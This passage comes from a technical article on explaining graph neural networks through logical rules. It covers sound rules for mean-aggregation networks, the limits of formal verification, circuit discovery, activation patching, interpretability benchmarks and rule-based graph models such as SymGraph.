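The finding that R-GCNs have no sound rules applies only to rules written in Datalog. The network with verified neighbours has an exact description, "the number of reports minus a tenth of the number of verified neighbours exceeds 2.5", but Datalog can't express it. A sound rule must also hold on graphs that may never occur, such as one where an account has 100 reports and 1,000 verified neighbours. A rule can therefore be unsound and still match the network on every realistic graph. The version of R-GCN that Morris and colleagues tested adds up the neighbours' vectors, whereas the original can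 divide by the number of neighbours.

### Rules for networks that average

*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* analyses networks that do divide. It keeps the weights non-negative, so averaging is the only way a new fact can lower a score. As an example, take a network that predicts "suspicious" when

$$x_v + \text{average}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\} - 0.8 \ge 0.$$

An unreported account with four neighbours, all reported, scores 0.2. Adding two unreported neighbours lowers the average to 4/6 and the score to about −0.13, so "at least four reported neighbours" is not a sound rule.

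The paper proves that this dilution rules out almost every condition on the neighbours. Suppose a rule that requires some number of reported neighbours were sound. Its condition would still hold however many blank neighbours we added, so the network would have to keep making the prediction. As the number of blank neighbours grows, the average approaches that of a single blank neighbour, so the network must also make the prediction for an account with just one blank neighbour. "Has at least one neighbour" would then be sound by itself, and the condition about reports would be unnecessary.

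The theorem covers rules built from "and", "or" and "at least $n$ neighbours such that". Any sound rule of this type reduces to simpler sound rules that use only facts about the node itself and whether it has at least one edge of a given type. In the example, the rule "the account is reported" is sound, but it misses an unreported account with four reported neighbours out of five. The network marks that account as suspicious because its score is exactly zero.

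The result depends on the "≥" in the network's threshold. If a network predicted "suspicious" whenever the average was strictly above zero, "at least one reported neighbour" would be sound, because adding unreported neighbours lowers the average but never to zero.

These simple rules are easy to check. The tester creates a node with the listed facts and a blank neighbour joined to it by the listed types of edge, then runs the network once. The number of rules is also finite. For datasets based on WordNet, a database of relations between words, there were 15 possible conditions and 11 possible conclusions, which gives 11 × 2¹⁵ = 360,448 rules. The researchers checked all of them except those that followed from a shorter sound rule.

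When no simple rule explains a prediction, the paper builds a longer one from facts about the node and its neighbours, out to as many steps as the network has rounds. The rule also caps the number of neighbours, so that extra ones cannot dilute the effect of those listed. For an unreported account with five neighbours, all reported, the rule would be "five reported neighbours and no more than five neighbours in total". Such a rule is always sound but may apply to very few other accounts.

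We can make the rule more general in two ways. We can drop facts, which also shortens the rule, as long as the network still makes the prediction. We can also raise the limit as long as additional blank neighbours don't change the prediction. In the example, we could require only four reports among the five neighbours (an average of 0.8) or allow a sixth neighbour (5/6, or about 0.83), but not both, because 4/6 is too low.

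The experiments compared normally trained networks with networks restricted to non-negative weights. The last column gives the average number of simple sound rules per restricted network, not counting rules that follow from shorter ones. On LUBM, FB237v1 and NELLv1, the search covered only short rules.

| Dataset | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, restricted | Sound rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM (universities) | 97.1 | 91.5 | 11.6 |
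| WN-hier (added rules: if R(x,y), then S(x,y)) | 99.5 | 99.8 | 22.6 |
| WN-sym (added rules: if R(x,y), then R(y,x)) | 99.4 | 100 | 0.4 |
| WN-hier_nmhier (some added rules contain "not") | 86.2 | 71.6 | 53.6 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 136 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7 | 95.5 | 0 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2 | 93.4 | 1 |

The restricted networks for WN18RRv1 are 95.5% accurate but have no sound rule of this kind. The WN-sym result is more striking because simple rules generated much of the data. These networks encode pairs in a way that allows a rule to be sound only if it keeps $x$ and $y$ in the same order, so "if R(x,y), then R(y,x)" can't be sound however well the network learns it. When Morris and colleagues trained a network with sum aggregation on the same kind of data, all the added rules were sound.

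Some of the sound rules are absurd. One network for LUBM classifies everything as a publication, because publications in that dataset have no incoming edges. A network for FB237v1 follows the rule that if an Olympic Games included a sport, then the Games and the sport have dated each other. An ordinary held-out set might well not include such a case, but checking the weights revealed the rule.

On LUBM, the researchers also explained the networks' correct positive predictions, an average of 1,990. Simple rules explained all but about 22 of these, and longer rules explained the rest. Overall, the explanations averaged 11 conditions, but a few very long ones raised the average, including one with 1,914 conditions for a single department. About one in eight positive predictions was incorrect. The researchers didn't explain these, although the method would work for them too and users would probably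 want explanations for them most.

### What algorithms can verify

A rule is unsound if it holds on some graph for which the network doesn't make the rule's prediction. Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that no algorithm can always answer questions of this type for graph classifiers if the graphs can be any size and their node labels can be rich enough. Such an algorithm could also solve Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about matching strings of symbols that no algorithm can solve in general. Proofs about particular networks are still possible, such as the one for Rule A.

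Sälzer and Lange showed that node classifiers can be verified if each node has a limited number of neighbours. For example, with at most ten neighbours per node and two rounds of message passing, a prediction depends on at most 1 + 10 + 90 = 101 nodes, which can be connected in only finitely many ways.

Verification may still take far too long. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) shows that verifying networks whose numbers have limited precision, as they do on real computers, is as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. All known algorithms for problems this hard can take exponential time. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) shows that the task becomes harder when the network also combines information from the whole graph, as graph classifiers usually do. These are worst-case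 results, so smaller or more restricted networks may be manageable.

### Correct outputs from a different algorithm

Even a rule that is both sound and complete doesn't show which steps the network takes. One example is a GNN that He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained on two tasks at once in *MINAR*. For each node, the network predicts the length of the shortest path from a source node and whether the source can reach the node within two steps. The standard method for the second task is breadth-first search, which marks the source's neighbours, then their neighbours, and ignores edge lengths. The network's accuracy on this task was 100%, so a rule based on breadth-first search would have had perfect fidelity on the test graphs.

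The weights told a different story. The network's score for "reachable" was

$$2.6463 - 0.2927\,h,$$

where $h$ is the value of a neuron that represents the shortest distance. The network therefore works out the distance first and calls a node reachable if that distance is small enough. The score reaches zero when $h$ is about 9.04. If someone made the edges to a reachable node long enough, breadth-first search would still mark it as reachable, but the network probably wouldn't. The test set, which included graphs of up to 200 nodes, did not reveal the difference.

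To find the relevant weights, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a given behaviour. The direct way is to remove each connection in turn and see how much the output changes, but that requires a separate run for each of about 18,000 connections. They used a faster approximation called attribution patching. It compares a graph with a corrupted copy that has the same nodes and edges but different features, and estimates the importance of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ as

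$$(z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j}.$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the values of neuron $i$ on the original and corrupted graphs, and the derivative measures how sensitive the difference in output is to neuron $j$. A GNN applies the same neurons at every node, so He and colleagues average the estimates over all nodes. They then join the most important connections into complete paths from input to output.

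The circuit for the two tasks has 11 connections. On its own, it gets 98.3% of reachability predictions right, so the rest of the network must affect a few cases. Without the circuit, accuracy drops to 82%, the same as predicting that every node is reachable.

They also trained a network on shortest paths alone. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this design, trained in a particular way, must learn the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeatedly updates each node's distance from those of its neighbours:

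$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} \{d_u + w_{u,v}\}.$$

The method recovered exactly the ten weights that the theory predicts. The test error was 0.0545 for the circuit alone, 0.0578 for the full network and about 21,871 for the network without the circuit.

The network performed well on test graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training, but those ten weights were not enough on their own until about round 3,000. In between, the network relied on a larger circuit that gradually shrank. A rule written from the network's outputs could have stayed the same throughout.

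A third network was trained on seven textbook algorithms together. Circuits for related tasks overlapped, including those for three algorithms that use edge lengths. But the network was only 36% accurate on depth-first search, so a circuit for that task can hardly implement the algorithm.

He and colleagues believe *MINAR* is the first attempt at automated circuit discovery in GNNs. All the networks they studied had learned classical algorithms, and a network that classifies molecules or papers may not contain such a tidy circuit.

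### Changing activations to test a predicate

A similar approach can test an individual predicate in a rule, once the tester has found where the network represents it. GCNeuron, for example, matches subgraph patterns to the neurons they activate. But a neuron can respond to a pattern without affecting the prediction.

Suppose the reported-accounts network had two internal neurons. Neuron $a$ counts the reports on an account and its neighbours, neuron $b$ counts the neighbours, and the score is $a + 0 \times b - 2.5$. Neuron $b$ matches Rule B's predicate perfectly, but changing its value never affects the score. Copying the value of $a$ from an account with three reports to account Q, which has two, raises Q's score from −0.5 to 0.5, as Rule A predicts. Copying an internal value from one run of a network into another is called activation patching.

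For a trained GNN, the test could go as follows:

1. Use training nodes to find a neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons, whose value shows whether the predicate is true.
2. Pick pairs of held-out nodes that differ on this predicate but agree on the rule's other predicates.
3. Copy the value from one node to the other and run the rest of the network.
4. Check whether the output changes as the rule says it should when only this predicate changes.
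5. Repeat with a randomly chosen combination of neurons and a change of the same size, as a control.

LogicXGNN's predicates suit this test because they contain thresholds on the embeddings. In its five-graph example, the rule for class 1 requires a node with two neighbours and an embedding value of at least 0.18. Graph G4 has two such nodes, and its other two nodes are below 0.18. If we lowered the first two to exactly 0.18, the rule would still hold, but the average over the graph would fall below 0.18. A network that classifies by this average, as the method's first decision tree assumes, would then switch to class 0.

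Changing one neuron at a time can miss the effect of redundant neurons. Suppose neurons $a_1$ and $a_2$ both count reports, and the score is $\max(a_1, a_2) - 2.5$. For an account with three reports, setting either neuron to zero leaves the score at 0.5, so neither seems to matter. Setting both to zero lowers the score to −2.5.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measures this blind spot for outputs that are cubic polynomials of the activations. When the connections between the patched sites are affine (linear plus a constant), patching one site at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the possible dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five. These figures match the share of polynomial terms that combine different sites, which is 3 of 10 with two sites and 40 of 56 with five. Testers should therefore also patch predicates in pairs, especially when the rule joins them with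 "and" or "or".

The choice of test affects the result here, as it does when editing graphs. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuit researchers find depends on how they divide the network into parts, which values they change and how they measure faithfulness.

### Practising on networks with known programs

Internal tests are easier to trust if they give the right answer on a network whose workings are already known. Such networks exist among transformers, the type behind most language models. The Tracr compiler turns a short program into a transformer, and the InterpBench benchmark contains versions of these transformers retrained so that their weights look more natural while each part keeps its role.

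*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of these transformers, with 163 labelled parts, to test agents based on four language models. The agents examined each part, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal by changing activations. The best agent chose the correct label from five possible roles for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label.

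Describing a part's exact role was harder. The highest score was 0.59 out of 1, even though descriptions could earn partial credit. The agent with that score, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the overall task of 83% of the transformers, so it was apparently better at recognising what a network computes than at explaining how the parts do it. Newer language models may have narrowed this gap.

The same kind of benchmark would be useful for GNN rules. Tena Cucala and colleagues identified a class of Datalog programs that each have an equivalent GNN. Researchers could perhaps use this result to build GNNs from known rules, retrain them to look more natural, and see which explanation methods recover the rules.

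### Models made of rules

Another option is to replace the GNN with a model that uses the rules themselves to make predictions. PL4XGL classifies a graph by finding the learned program that describes it best and returning that program's label. GDLNN feeds the results of such programs into a neural network, so its final step still needs explaining. A less drastic option is to restrict the GNN itself. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) does this so that each score splits exactly into contributions from individual node features, which slightly reduces accuracy.

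*Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SymGraph, which uses no neural networks. It gives each node a code for the shape of its neighbourhood and groups the neighbourhood's nodes by their structural position. A decision tree for each shape then sorts nodes by the features found in each position. Each combination of a shape and a leaf of its tree is a predicate. To classify a graph, SymGraph counts the nodes that satisfy each predicate and passes the counts to another decision tree, which can learn rules such as "at least two rings and no stars".

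SymGraph can distinguish some graphs that an ordinary message-passing GNN can't, such as a graph of two separate three-atom rings and a single six-atom ring when every node has the same features. It can do this because an atom's two neighbours are joined to each other in the smaller rings but not in the larger one. Unlike GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, SymGraph can also use how many times a pattern occurs in its rules.

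Geng and colleagues report that SymGraph outperforms other self-explainable GNNs and trains 10 to 100 times faster, using only a CPU. That comparison doesn't show that it matches the best ordinary GNNs. For better accuracy, users can replace the final decision tree with a random forest, which combines many trees, but they then get a ranking of the important predicates instead of a single readable rule.

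Because SymGraph relies on exact shapes, it would need many separate predicates to express Rule A, as GraphTrail would. A new account whose neighbourhood has a shape absent from the training data would satisfy none of these predicates, although Rule A could still classify it.

Each of these models computes its output by applying its rules, so fidelity is 100% by definition. The rules can still be bad. If well-connected accounts in the training data usually had reports nearby, a rule-based model could learn Rule B and would then actually flag accounts for having three neighbours. The new model also doesn't explain a GNN that is already in use. If a bank has been flagging accounts with a GNN, SymGraph's rules won't show why that GNN flagged a particular customer last year.
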